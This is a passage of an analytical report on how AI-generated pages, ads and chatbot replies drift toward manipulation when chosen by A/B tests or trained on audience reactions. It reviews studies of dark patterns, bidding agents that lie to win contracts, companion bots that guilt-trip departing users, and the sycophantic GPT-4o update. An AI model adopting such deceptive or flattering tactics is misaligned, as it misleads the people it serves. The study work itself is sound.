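In a second study, Chen and colleagues tested whether three instructions could make pages less deceptive. They used DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and six of the components from the first study. The first instruction was to avoid deceptive or manipulative designs. The second gave six rules that paraphrased the five families of dark pattern. The third gave 12 rules based on human values, such as ensuring informed consent, protecting people's economic interests and helping them feel calm and in control. The models produced 216 new components, 72 for each instruction. The table compares them with the matching components from the first study.

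| Instruction | Components with a deceptive design (of 72) | Interface interference | Forced action | Social engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No goal | 39 (54.2%) | 43 | 15 | 11 |
| User interests (usability) | 41 (56.9%) | 48 | 11 | 10 |
| Avoid deceptive designs | 35 (48.6%) | 37 | 7 | 11 |
| Six rules defining deception | 33 (45.8%) | 24 | 6 | 12 |
| Twelve rules on human values | 28 (38.9%) | 26 | 6 | 11 |

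The human-values prompt did best, with a rate 15.3 points below the baseline. Chen and colleagues think it worked because the models could turn the values into concrete choices, such as labelling a button "View Details" instead of "Buy Now". Usability principles may have failed because a manipulative design can easily satisfy them. For example, one model gave a sales banner bright colour gradients and cited high visibility as the reason.

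These differences could be due to chance. A test across all five instructions gave a *p*-value of 0.21, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of the human-values instruction runs from a 31-percentage-point reduction to a 1-point increase. The whole improvement came from Gemini, whose deceptive components fell from 22 out of 36 to 11, while DeepSeek's stayed at 17.

Instances of social engineering, shown in the last column of the table, stayed between 10 and 12 whatever the instruction, which is more worrying than the uncertainty. The better prompts produced calmer colours and fewer forced steps, but no fewer urgency messages and similar tactics. The study also replaced the business targets with the human-values rules and did not combine the two. An operator running conversion experiments would need the rules to work alongside a sales target.

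Another approach is to let the model write the page and then ask it to fix the result. Schäfer, Preuschoff and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Detect, Just Correct*, built 26 test pages and page elements, 22 of them manipulative, and gave the code to GPT-4o with the instruction "Make that less manipulative". They fed each redesign back with the same instruction, for ten rounds in all, and repeated the process five times. The results were best after three rounds, when GPT-4o had completely removed the manipulation in 45% of cases, partly removed it in another 24%, and had broken the page in 16%.

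Some repairs introduced new deception. When GPT-4o removed wording that shamed people for declining an offer, it often greyed out one of the buttons, which made a usable option look disabled. It also reversed the meaning of a confusingly worded checkbox and invented a promise that customers could cancel a subscription at any time. An agent that repaired its own pages this way could add false claims while removing pushy wording.

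Schäfer and colleagues then wrote a longer prompt with 12 extra rules aimed at these mistakes. After three rounds, the new prompt removed the manipulation completely in 72% of cases and partly in 19%, and it caused serious damage in 3%. The invented promise about cancelling occasionally came back. Because they wrote the rules after seeing GPT-4o fail on the same 26 designs, the improvement would probably be smaller on new ones. Their study left out most forms of obstruction, forced action and sneaking, which rewriting a page's code often cannot fix.

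### Comparison with shops that people made

Models learned to write web pages from pages people made, so a high rate of dark patterns may simply reflect what is already online. The usual human baseline is *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019). Their software visited about 53,000 product pages on 11,286 English-language shopping sites, put items in the cart and tried to reach the checkout. It collected text along the way and grouped similar passages, which researchers then read for dark patterns. They found 1,818 instances on 1,254 of the sites (11.1%).

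This figure and the 55.8% do not show that models are five times as deceptive as people, because the two were measured differently. Mathur and colleagues examined only text and call their figure a lower bound. They could not detect most manipulation by colour or style, which is a large part of what the audit counted. Their software reached the checkout from only 66 of a sample of 100 product pages. Broader methods give much higher rates for human work. Schäfer and colleagues cite a study that found deceptive patterns in 95% of 240 apps from the Google Play Store.

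The two figures also measure different things, since one is for whole sites and the other is for single components. If each component independently had a 52.5% chance of containing a deceptive design, a shop assembled from five components would have a 98% chance of containing at least one deceptive design. Nobody knows the rate per component for the human-made sites.

Chen and colleagues compare the two sets of results by type and conclude that models use more interface interference and forced action than human designers do, and less social engineering. The finding about interface interference is doubtful, because the human-made sites were analyzed with a method that reads only text, which would miss most of it. A fair test would have people and models build the same components and have the same annotators assess them, which none of these studies did.

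The human baseline is more informative for outright deception. Mathur and colleagues revisited sites with countdown timers and other changing messages every four hours for five days to check whether the claims were true. They found deceptive practices on 183 sites, or 1.6% of all the sites in the study. Researchers cannot run this check on a generated page until a business publishes it, so there is no equivalent figure for generated pages.

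### Newer models

All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and no one appears to have published the same measurements for models released in 2026. Newer models may follow an instruction to be honest more reliably, but they may also be better at finding whatever raises sales, so the old rates are a poor guide to how newer models behave.

In *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting?* (2026), Lin proposes to collect 600 designs from three kinds of AI design tool, using prompts that range from neutral to openly manipulative. Each dark pattern would receive 1, 3 or 5 points for severity, and a tool's score would be the sum. This weighting would help because a missing privacy note would not automatically count as much as a hidden charge. But the scale ranks patterns by the kind of harm they do, without directly accounting for whether a claim is false. A fake countdown could fall under "mild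 social engineering", which earns 1 point, while terms hidden in low-contrast text earn 3.

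## How picking the winning variant favours manipulation

An experiment loop publishes whichever draft scores highest, so the share of deceptive pages among a model's first drafts can understate the risk. If misleading visitors raises the score, deceptive pages that are rare among the drafts can be common among the winners, even if the model never gets any better at deception.

### Two ways to raise one number

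Let *m* be a variant's effect on the target metric, and split it into two parts:

*m* = *b* + *d*

Here *b* is the gain from serving visitors better, and *d* is the gain from misleading them. A clearer description of the newspaper has a positive *b* and a *d* of zero. The invented line "Only 12 subscriptions left at this price" has a *b* of zero, so its whole gain of 0.6 percentage points is *d*. An A/B test measures only the total, *m*, so a page with *b* = 0.3 and *d* = 0 loses to a page with *b* = −0.1 and *d* = 0.5, even though the winner serves visitors worse than the page it replaces.

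Picking the highest *m* favours variants that are high in either part. Which part contributes more depends on how much each one varies between proposals. If *b* and *d* are independent and both follow a bell curve, the expected share of the winner's lead over the average proposal that comes from misleading people is

σ*d*² / (σ*b*² + σ*d*²),

where σ*b* and σ*d* are the standard deviations of the two parts. With standard deviations of 0.2 points for *b* and 0.3 points for *d*, the share is 0.09 / 0.13, or 69%. A winner 0.9 points above the average proposal would then owe about 0.6 of those points to misleading visitors. On a page that people have been improving for years, the honest gains still to be found are probably small. That lowers σ*b* and raises the share, so a well-tuned page may be where a loop is most likely to turn to deception.

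### A rare kind of variant that usually wins

Most proposals will not mislead anyone, so a bell curve describes *d* poorly. A simpler model treats each proposal as either manipulative or honest. Suppose that 5% are manipulative, which is about half of the most that Chen and colleagues' earlier shop audit would support for outright false claims. Suppose also that any manipulative variant beats every honest one. An honest variant can then win only if all *n* proposals are honest, so the probability of a manipulative winner is

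1 − 0.95^*n*.

The chance that a manipulative variant wins is 5% with one proposal, 64% with 20 and 99.4% with 100, even though the model's habits are the same in all three cases. Five rounds of 20 proposals also give 99.4%, because a manipulative winner becomes the page that later proposals have to beat, and under this assumption no honest proposal can beat it. YouTube's agents already run experiments on this scale.

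The formula assumes that proposals are independent, but proposals from one model often resemble each other. If either all or none of the 20 drafts in a round were manipulative, the probability would stay at 5%. Real loops presumably fall between these two cases.

The assumption that manipulation always wins is also too strong. Suppose instead that the scores of manipulative and non-manipulative variants follow bell curves of the same width, but the manipulative ones have a higher average. The table shows the probability that the winner is manipulative when 5% of proposed variants are.

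| Average advantage of manipulative variants | 20 proposals | 100 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| One standard deviation | 20% | 32% |
| Two standard deviations | 42% | 76% |
| They always win | 64% | 99.4% |

With an advantage of one standard deviation, a manipulative variant beats a randomly chosen honest one about 76% of the time. It wins the contest much less often because it has to beat every honest variant. Still, manipulative variants make up 20% of winners in the smaller contest, four times their share of the proposals.

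More proposals do not always make a manipulative variant more likely to win. Suppose that one proposal in 100 is an honest breakthrough that beats everything else, and that manipulative variants beat all the other honest ones. A manipulative variant then wins only if the loop finds at least one of them and no breakthrough, which has a probability of 0.99^*n* − 0.94^*n*. This is 53% with 20 proposals but only 36% with 100, because a longer search is more likely to find a breakthrough. An honest breakthrough may only delay the problem, though, because the two parts of *m* add together. In the next round, the agent can put a false stock warning on the breakthrough page and gain from both.

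Random measurement errors weaken every kind of selection. If the errors vary as much as the true effects do, an advantage of two standard deviations shrinks to about 1.4. Companies with more visitors have smaller errors, so they select more accurately for whatever raises the metric, including deception.

### How well manipulation works on people

Experiments can measure how large the advantage is in practice. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, offered American adults an identity-theft protection plan that was free at first and then charged a monthly fee. One group saw plain buttons to accept or decline. A second group saw acceptance marked as "recommended", with "other options" as the only alternative, and those who still declined had to give a reason. A third group faced the same obstacles, then several unskippable screens of information about identity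 theft and a confusingly worded final question.

Of the people shown the plain version, 11.3% accepted. The mild dark patterns raised this to 25.8% and the aggressive ones to 41.9%. These effects are very large for a conversion experiment. The newspaper could barely detect its 0.6-point gain with 10,000 visitors per page, but about 110 people per version would usually be enough to detect the difference between the plain and mild versions. The aggressive version left people noticeably angrier, while the mild version generally did not.

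The result does not hold for every tactic. In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested tactics separately and found that hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked best. Messages urging people to act now did not raise acceptance, so the newspaper's stock warning might well have lost its test. This is less reassuring than it seems, because a loop that tries many tactics drops the ones that fail. Its results depend on the most effective tactic it finds, and the average effect of all the tactics is a poor guide to how well that one works.

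These participants were answering a survey and had no existing relationship with the seller. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) analyses a comparable test that StubHub, a ticket resale site, ran on its real customers. Until August 2015, StubHub showed prices with all fees included. For under two weeks that month, half of its US visitors saw prices without the fees until they reached checkout. The fees came to about 15% of the ticket price plus any delivery charge.

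Customers who did not see the fees in advance were 14% more likely to buy and spent about 21% more. Part of the extra revenue came from people choosing more expensive seats, since a percentage fee hides more money when the ticket price is higher. StubHub then hid the fees across its whole site. People designed this test and made the decision, but they followed the same rule an agent would and chose the winning version, which delayed the information about fees.

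Every buyer saw the full price before paying, so this is a less clear case of manipulation than an invented stock limit. Buyers got the false impression earlier, while they were comparing tickets. Blake and colleagues found that customers who first saw the fees at checkout went back to look at other listings more often, which suggests that showing the fees late had made prices harder to compare.

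A large German cinema got a different result with a similar tactic. In a study that Blake and colleagues discuss, the cinema hid a surcharge for 3D films until checkout. More customers started to buy, but more of them gave up when they saw the full price, and the two effects cancelled out. A loop testing that change would have measured no gain to justify keeping it. The results may differ because StubHub visitors choose among many seats, while someone buying a ticket for one particular film has little to compare.

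### Goodbyes in companion apps

An app that earns money from people's time might test variants of a chatbot's reply to someone who wants to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied such replies in companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye, 200 times in each of six popular apps.

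In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. The rate ranged from 13.5% in Chai to 59% in PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced none. Flourish is a public benefit corporation and, unlike the other five, sold no premium extras at the time, which fits the idea that commercial incentives matter. But a single exception is weak evidence. De Freitas and colleagues also do not know whether the replies came from developers' instructions, training or some form of optimisation.

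Their experiments bear more directly on selection. In one, 1,161 people chatted with a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The chatbot answered with one of six replies, five of them based on tactics found in the apps. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people imagined receiving one of the replies from a company's app. They rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they intended to stop using the app and to speak badly of it. The table combines the results of both experiments.

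| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds in the chat | Intention to quit the app | Intention to speak badly of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 | 35 |
| Hook: one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 | 36 |
| Restraint: grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 | 67 |
| Pressure: demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 | 52 |
| Guilt about leaving early | 0.98 | 43 | 48 | 39 |
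| Neediness: exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 | 62 |

In this small test, all five manipulative replies kept people in the chat longer than the neutral one. An agent that picked the reply drawing the most messages would choose the hook, in which the chatbot says it has one more thing to say before the user goes. When De Freitas and colleagues repeated the test with another 1,160 people, the hook raised curiosity but left enjoyment unchanged. It worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15.

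The risk to the company came mostly from the cruder tactics. Restraint and neediness sharply increased people's intention to quit the app, their intention to criticise it, and their belief that the company should be legally liable. Pressure to answer increased the first two. The hook did not increase any of the three by a statistically significant amount, even though participants judged it more manipulative than the neutral reply. A guardrail metric based on these measures would therefore filter out the replies that offend people but keep the hook, which was the most effective.

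The experiments show less about how much harm the hook does. Many of the extra messages were short and polite, and in a sample of conversations that continued, three-quarters of the participants repeated that they were leaving. Staying 80 seconds longer with a chatbot once does little harm. The harm could add up over hundreds of goodbyes, or people could learn to ignore the hook. De Freitas and colleagues did not follow anyone over time, and they measured the downsides by what participants said they would do in an imagined situation.

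### The "pre-approved" credit cards

Companies rarely publish tests in which a false claim won, but the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, obtained the records of one. Its complaint, *In the Matter of Credit Karma, LLC* (2022), is against a company that shows people their credit scores and advertises credit cards to them. The complaint alleges that from at least February 2018 to April 2021, Credit Karma told members they were "pre-approved" for cards although the card companies had approved nobody. For many of these offers, the card companies turned down almost a third of applicants.

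Credit Karma had run A/B tests comparing "pre-approved" with a claim that the member had "Excellent" odds of approval, and more people clicked on "pre-approved". The public complaint redacts the size of the gain but quotes an internal document that attributes it to the "certainty" that "pre-approved" gave people. That certainty was false, so on the FTC's account the gain was almost entirely *d*, the part that comes from misleading people.

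The test did not measure the harm that came after the click, when people formally applied to another company and were refused. The application also put a credit check on their record, which in many cases lowered their credit score. Credit Karma did hear about the problem. Its training materials warned customer service staff to expect questions from people who had been declined for a pre-approved card, and one support employee conceded to a customer that an offer with only a good chance of approval should be described that way.

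If the allegations are right, people at Credit Karma understood what the winning claim did, so this was not selected manipulation in the sense used here. An agent that saw only the click rates would have picked the same claim without that understanding. Credit Karma settled for $3 million in January 2023, and under the FTC's final order it neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Because the FTC chose to bring this case, it can't show how common such tests are, but it does show a false claim beating a more cautious one in a real company's experiments and then staying in use for years.

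### Whether lost custom would correct it

Many people in business would expect manipulation to win only when the test is too short, because deceived customers may leave. On this view, a company that measured for a year would see refunds, cancellations and lost sales, and the misleading variant would fall behind.

The newspaper's false stock warning brought in 460 subscribers, compared with 400 for the honest page. If the newspaper counts current subscribers, the warning keeps its lead until 60 of the 460, or 13%, leave because of it. Those 60 would have to discover that the claim was false, care enough to cancel and succeed in doing so. If the newspaper counts revenue, even more would have to leave, since each of them pays until they do.

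*Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* (Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain, 2026) provides the best test of the objection. The researchers worked with a large European newspaper that randomly varied the trial offers it showed to about 1.4 million readers who reached its paywall. Some trials turned into a full-price subscription unless the reader cancelled (auto-renewal), and others ended automatically (auto-cancel). The offers also varied in length (two or four weeks) and price (free or €0.99). They then tracked subscriptions of every kind for 20 months after the trial.

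During the trial period, auto-renewal reduced the number of readers who subscribed by 35%, because many readers foresaw that they might forget to cancel. In the months after the trial, the auto-renewal group spent 20% to 38% more days as subscribers than the auto-cancel group. This lead shrank, and from about the twelfth month the auto-cancel group was ahead again. Over the whole period, 23% fewer readers in the auto-renewal group ever subscribed.

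The extra subscriptions in the middle months were mostly unwanted. In the two weeks after the trial, more than half of the readers whose subscriptions had renewed automatically did not visit the site. Miller and colleagues estimate that a reader prone to inertia had an 81% to 85% chance each month of failing to cancel a subscription they no longer wanted. At 85%, about 38% of these readers would still be paying after six months.

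The number of subscribers supports the objection, since a company that stopped counting after six months would have picked the contract that left it with fewer subscribers in the long run. The revenue data do not support it. Total revenue after the trial was higher under auto-renewal throughout, by about 2.5 cents for every reader who saw an offer, compared with average revenue of roughly 29 cents, although the difference was no longer statistically significant from the sixteenth month. Miller and colleagues suggest that businesses which promise easy cancellation might earn more, but their 20 months of data do not yet show this. The choice of measure therefore mattered as much as the length of the experiment. If a loop had been maximising revenue, the data would have given no clear reason to drop auto-renewal even after 20 months.

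Customers can also resist auto-renewal more easily than deception. Readers in the experiment could see the terms, and Miller and colleagues estimate that 83% to 92% of the inert readers knew they were prone to inertia. Some seem to have held the offer against the newspaper, because the auto-renewal group later included fewer of the newspaper's keenest potential readers. People cannot take precautions against a false claim they believe. Because customers in the experiment understood the offer and could have bought a subscription at any time, their response was probably close to the strongest correction that customers can provide.

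The objection holds best when customers come back often, find out what happened and can easily go elsewhere. A café that lies about its prices soon loses its regulars. The cinema's customers noticed the surcharge before paying, and hiding it gained nothing even in the short run. In cases like these, a longer test is an obvious and effective safeguard.

Extending the test from two weeks to two years adds little beyond refunds and complaints when people buy only once, because someone who chooses a wedding venue or a funeral plan under false pressure has no later purchases to withhold. Even frequent buyers do not always learn from experience. Blake and colleagues found that StubHub's experienced customers also bought more when the site hid its fees, though the effect on them was smaller.

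Leaving can also be difficult. The inert newspaper readers faced no special obstacles and still went on paying for months. A hidden cancel button would keep them longer, and the higher retention would look like loyalty. Retention can be just as misleading for a service that holds years of someone's photographs or messages, or for a chatbot that a lonely person has come to depend on. In these cases a longer test can favour the manipulative variant, because each extra month adds revenue from people who would rather have left.

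People often never learn that a claim was false, or don't connect their loss with it. People who were refused a "pre-approved" card could easily have blamed their own credit history. The FTC received roughly 30 complaints about these offers in the five years before it announced the case, and nearly 900 in the five months after. It later sent notices to 497,425 people who might have been eligible for payment. There was about one early complaint for every 16,000 of them, far too few to show up in a guardrail metric based on complaints to the regulator. The FTC eventually sent more than $2.5 million to 50,994 people who had filed valid claims, or about $50 each.

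Even when customers find out and leave, an A/B test can miss the damage. If word spreads that the newspaper invents its stock limits, readers who saw the honest page will hear about it too. Sign-ups then fall in both groups, while the difference between them, which decides the test, may hardly change. The damage can also appear long after the test has ended. Auto-renewal lost its lead in subscriptions only after about a year. By then, an agent working at A/B Agent's pace of five rounds in eight days would have run more than 200 further rounds, each building on the winning contract.

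## Training models on what audiences choose

A company can use test results to train the model that writes the variants, so that its next drafts resemble earlier winners. In the previous section's examples, the model stayed the same however many tests its pages won or lost. Training the model this way makes mistakes harder to undo. An operator can delete a misleading page, but a habit the model has learned will appear on pages nobody has tested yet. Removing the habit means retraining the model or going back to an older version.

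### Copying the winners

The simplest method is rejection fine-tuning. The newspaper's model would write two or more versions of a message, and an audience would choose between them. After many rounds, the newspaper would keep only the winners and adjust the model's parameters to make it more likely to write similar text. The newspaper would then repeat the process with the updated model.

The training step minimises a quantity called the loss:

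loss = −average of log π(winning text | task),

where π is the probability that the model gives to the winning text when it sees the task. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to reproduce the winners. It contains no term for truth, so if a winner included a false stock warning, the model learns the warning along with everything else.

Suppose a share *p* of the drafts is manipulative, and a manipulative draft beats an honest one with probability *w*. If drafts compete in pairs and the trained model reproduces the mix of winners exactly, the manipulative share after one round is

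*p* + *p*(1 − *p*)(2*w* − 1).

The share grows whenever *w* is above one half. In the last section, an advantage of one standard deviation gave a manipulative variant a 76% chance of beating an honest one. With that value and a starting share of 5%, one round of training raises the share to 7.5%, five rounds to 33% and ten rounds to 89%. Real training copies the winners less exactly. If the audience recognizes false claims and prefers honest drafts, *w* is below one half and the same training makes the model more honest.

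### Sales pitches for simulated customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tried the method on two small, freely downloadable models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o mini simulated the audience of 20 customers, whose profiles included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*.

For each of 1,024 electronics products on Amazon, the model read the product description and wrote two sales pitches. Each customer picked one. El and Zou trained the model on the pitch the majority chose and the reasoning the model had written before it. They also tried text feedback, which also trains the model to predict what the customers thought of both pitches. They then tested the trained models on 1,024 other products and had GPT-4o check the pitches for misrepresentation. The win rates below are against the untrained model, so 50% means no improvement.

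| Model and training | Win rate | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% | +57% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | +40% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | +6% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14% |

The relative changes look large because the starting rates were low. Qwen's 57% increase is a rise from about 9 misleading pitches to about 15, and Llama's 14% increase is from about 23 to about 27. Differences this small could easily be due to which products were in the sample. But misrepresentation also rose in all four comparisons that used a second simulated audience, which El and Zou described only by traits such as age and income. A small real increase is therefore more likely than it would seem from the individual figures.

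The table gives little evidence that deception sold the products. Qwen's misrepresentation rose most in the run where its win rate hardly changed. Llama made four extra misleading pitches under text feedback. Even if all four had won, they would have added less than half a percentage point to its win rate, which rose by almost six points. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different Llama training runs, the first from rejection fine-tuning and the second from text feedback.

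El and Zou ran the same procedure on election speeches and on social media posts about news articles. The clearest increase was in Qwen's posts. After text feedback, 4.79% of them contained what El and Zou call disinformation, up from 1.66%, a rise too large to be chance. In Llama's posts, the rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Across all three tasks, harm fell after training in two of the 20 comparisons with the first audience and seven of the 20 with the second. So training on an audience's choices often made these models more harmful, but not always.

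The labels also need to be read carefully. "Disinformation" meant any figure that was missing from the source, whether or not it was true. In one post, the model changed "at least 78" deaths in a bombing to 80. The sales check asked GPT-4o whether a pitch recommended or minimised unfair or deceptive practices, which is an indirect way to find false claims. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of 20 pitches. In one example, the untrained model did not mention a watch case's material, while the model trained with text feedback praised its "soft and flexible silicone material". The product description did not mention silicone, so the model could have detected that the claim was unsupported, but not whether it was false.

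All of this happened even though the prompt told the model to write a pitch "while staying true to the provided description". El and Zou conclude that such instructions are fragile. But they did not train a model without the instruction, so the instruction may have prevented a larger increase. Even after training, at least 96% of the sales pitches passed the check with both simulated audiences.

To test whether real people liked the results, the researchers showed 38 people pairs of descriptions for 49 products, one from the original Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback. Participants preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, almost exactly what the simulated customers had predicted. The reported *p*-value of 0.00016 was calculated as if the 925 choices were independent, but they came from only 38 people, so the evidence is somewhat weaker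 than that value suggests. The test supports the claim that training on simulated customers can produce text that real people prefer. It did not measure whether the preferred descriptions were true or whether they led to purchases.

### Bidding agents that rewrite their instructions

A system can also learn from its wins and losses without changing its parameters. Kuaishou's AgentX, for instance, revises its agents' written instructions. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai et al., 2026) studied how this kind of learning affects honesty when agents compete for work.

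The experiment used 50 scenarios in which two agents bid for a client's contract. Each agent had a private profile with its true skills, costs and delivery time. GPT-4o played both the client, who saw only the bidders' statements, and an auditor, who compared those statements with the profiles. After winning or losing, an agent reflected on the result and rewrote its own instructions once. The agents ran on six leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

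Before the rewrite, when the instructions did not mention deception, the agents already made at least one false statement in 84% to 94% of sessions, depending on the model. After it, they did so in 90% to 98%. The share of turns that contained a falsehood rose more clearly, for example from 64% to 78% for GPT-5. Win rates rose from between 2% and 10% to between 20% and 48%, but these are difficult to interpret because the two bidders' win rates before the rewrite added up to 12% at most, even though the client was instructed to name one of them as the winner.

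Ying and colleagues also told some agents to improve by being honest. These agents still won often, and Gemini won every time. They made false statements in fewer turns, but Gemini and Kimi made over five false claims per session, compared with fewer than four for agents that had reflected without guidance. The agents' basic instructions still permitted deception in this part of the study, which conflicted with the honesty advice. When agents used their rewritten instructions in new scenarios, deceptive strategies worked better than honest ones. Two of the three models won all of their new contracts with deceptive instructions, while Qwen won 67% with honest ones.

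The contest resembles selling in that the bidder knows more than the buyer and is rewarded for winning. But at least one scenario was built so that an honest bidder would struggle. The client wanted an online shop within 14 days for $5,000, but one bidder needed 21 days and the other needed $6,500. A newspaper selling subscriptions, by contrast, can usually find some true reason to subscribe. The client also could not check a reference, inspect the finished work or warn anyone else about a dishonest bidder.

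The study shows that agents readily deceive when nobody checks and they can win only by hiding a weakness. Each agent's instructions contained the true profile, so this manipulation was chosen rather than selected. The study does not establish Ying and colleagues' claim that deception is an "evolutionarily stable strategy", because a single rewrite cannot show the outcome of repeated competition.

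Other simulations have produced mixed results. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), bargaining agents trained to maximise their own gains became more deceptive, even though deception itself was not rewarded. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found no clear change in lying after 50 steps of training towards a business goal, while fine-tuning on honest outcomes reduced lying.

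### Facebook ads trained on clicks

Meta trained a model called AdLlama on real customers' clicks on earlier ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses the model to suggest new wordings for an advertiser's text.

Advertisers on Facebook had long tested several human-written texts with the same picture and target audience. Meta collected about 7 million pairs of such texts and noted which one in each pair had the higher click-through rate, the share of views that led to a click. It used them to train a reward model, which gives any text a score *r*. The scores predict the winner of a pair by the formula

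P(text 1 gets the higher click rate) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)).

The reward model picked the right text in about 57% of new pairs, only slightly better than chance. AdLlama then generated ads, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to produce text that the reward model scored highly. Two penalties kept it from drifting too far from the original model or writing ads that were too long.

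Meta tested AdLlama for ten weeks in early 2024 on 34,849 American advertisers. About half got suggestions from AdLlama, and the rest got them from a model that had only learned to imitate good ads. The click-through rate was about 3.3% with AdLlama and 3.1% with the other model, a relative gain of 6.7% (95% confidence interval roughly 0.7% to 13%). So even a weak predictor of clicks can change how people respond when it is applied to enough text.

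Jiang and colleagues report no measure of misleading text, so their experiment doesn't establish whether the extra clicks came from clearer ads or exaggerated ones. The reward model was trained on what had attracted clicks, without information about whether the offers were real. During training, the scores kept rising after the text began to get repetitive or irrelevant. Meta therefore used a second reward model and a small number of human ratings to choose an earlier version of the model. Those checks can catch bad writing, but they might miss a fluent false claim.

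Two features of the system limited the danger. Advertisers had to select a suggestion before anyone saw it, and they could recognize false claims about their own business, such as a wrong end date for a sale. Meta had also trained AdLlama only once, on ads that people had written. Jiang and colleagues suggest training the model further on the results of AI-written ads, which would let it learn from how audiences respond to its own writing.

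### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o trained partly on the reactions of ChatGPT users. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that its answers aimed to please users at the expense of honesty. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

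OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

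Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Its standard evaluations generally looked good too, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy. OpenAI released the model anyway, giving more weight to the positive results than to the testers' impression.

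The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on the company's community forum, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It has since said it will hold back a model over problems such as deception even when the A/B tests look good.

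Insincere praise is manipulative when the user takes it for an honest opinion. Nobody at OpenAI had asked for it, and it passed an A/B test without anyone identifying it, so the episode closely matches selected manipulation. It is also the best evidence here that the problem can occur in a real product. But OpenAI published no figures from the A/B test and did not isolate the effect of the thumbs-up signal. In other experiments, training on that signal has led models to single out susceptible users. The flattery was obvious enough for OpenAI to notice within two days. A subtler change with the same test results could have stayed in place for much longer.

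### Political persuasion and accuracy

The largest experiment to measure both chatbots' influence on real people and the accuracy of their claims was about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults chatted with a language model that was usually instructed to change their minds about a political issue. Participants rated their agreement before and after the chat. A second model with web access then rated the accuracy of the chatbots' claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

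Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of learning from successful conversations. In the first, they trained two Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment, which is close to rejection fine-tuning with a real audience. In the second, they left the chatbot unchanged and trained a separate reward model to predict which reply would change a person's opinion most. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score.

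| Method | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (could be chance) | +4.89 points |
| Sending the highest-scoring reply | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |

Imitation made the models more accurate but hardly more persuasive, the opposite of what *Moloch's Bargain* would suggest. One possible reason is that the persuasive conversations came from other models, including GPT-4o, so the Llama models may have learned some of their accuracy. In true rejection fine-tuning, by contrast, a model trains on its own winning drafts. The second method did make replies more persuasive and less accurate, but it only selected among replies and didn't change the model that wrote them.

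The chatbots that made the most factual claims were the most persuasive. Asking a model to use facts and evidence made it more persuasive but often less accurate. For GPT-4o's March 2025 version, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under the others. To test whether the falsehoods themselves persuaded people, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information. Its claims became less accurate, but it was no more persuasive. The falsehoods therefore seem to have been a side effect of making more claims. If the same is true of sales text, an operator could remove false claims and lose few conversions. It may not be, since Credit Karma's false "pre-approved" label outperformed a more cautious one.

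A newer experiment suggests the opposite about which training works. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions. Training a model on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations. A further stage, which taught the model to prefer more persuasive arguments to less persuasive ones, added only 0.03. The starting model was unusual because the researchers had removed its tendency to refuse requests and then trained it on conspiracy websites. Together, the two studies leave it unclear whether imitating successful messages makes a model more persuasive.

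### What a simulated audience leaves out

The studies differ in who judged the messages and in whether anyone checked that they were true.

| Study | Who judged the messages | What the judgments changed | Check on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| El and Zou | GPT-4o mini as customers, voters and readers | The model's parameters | GPT-4o compared each message with its source |
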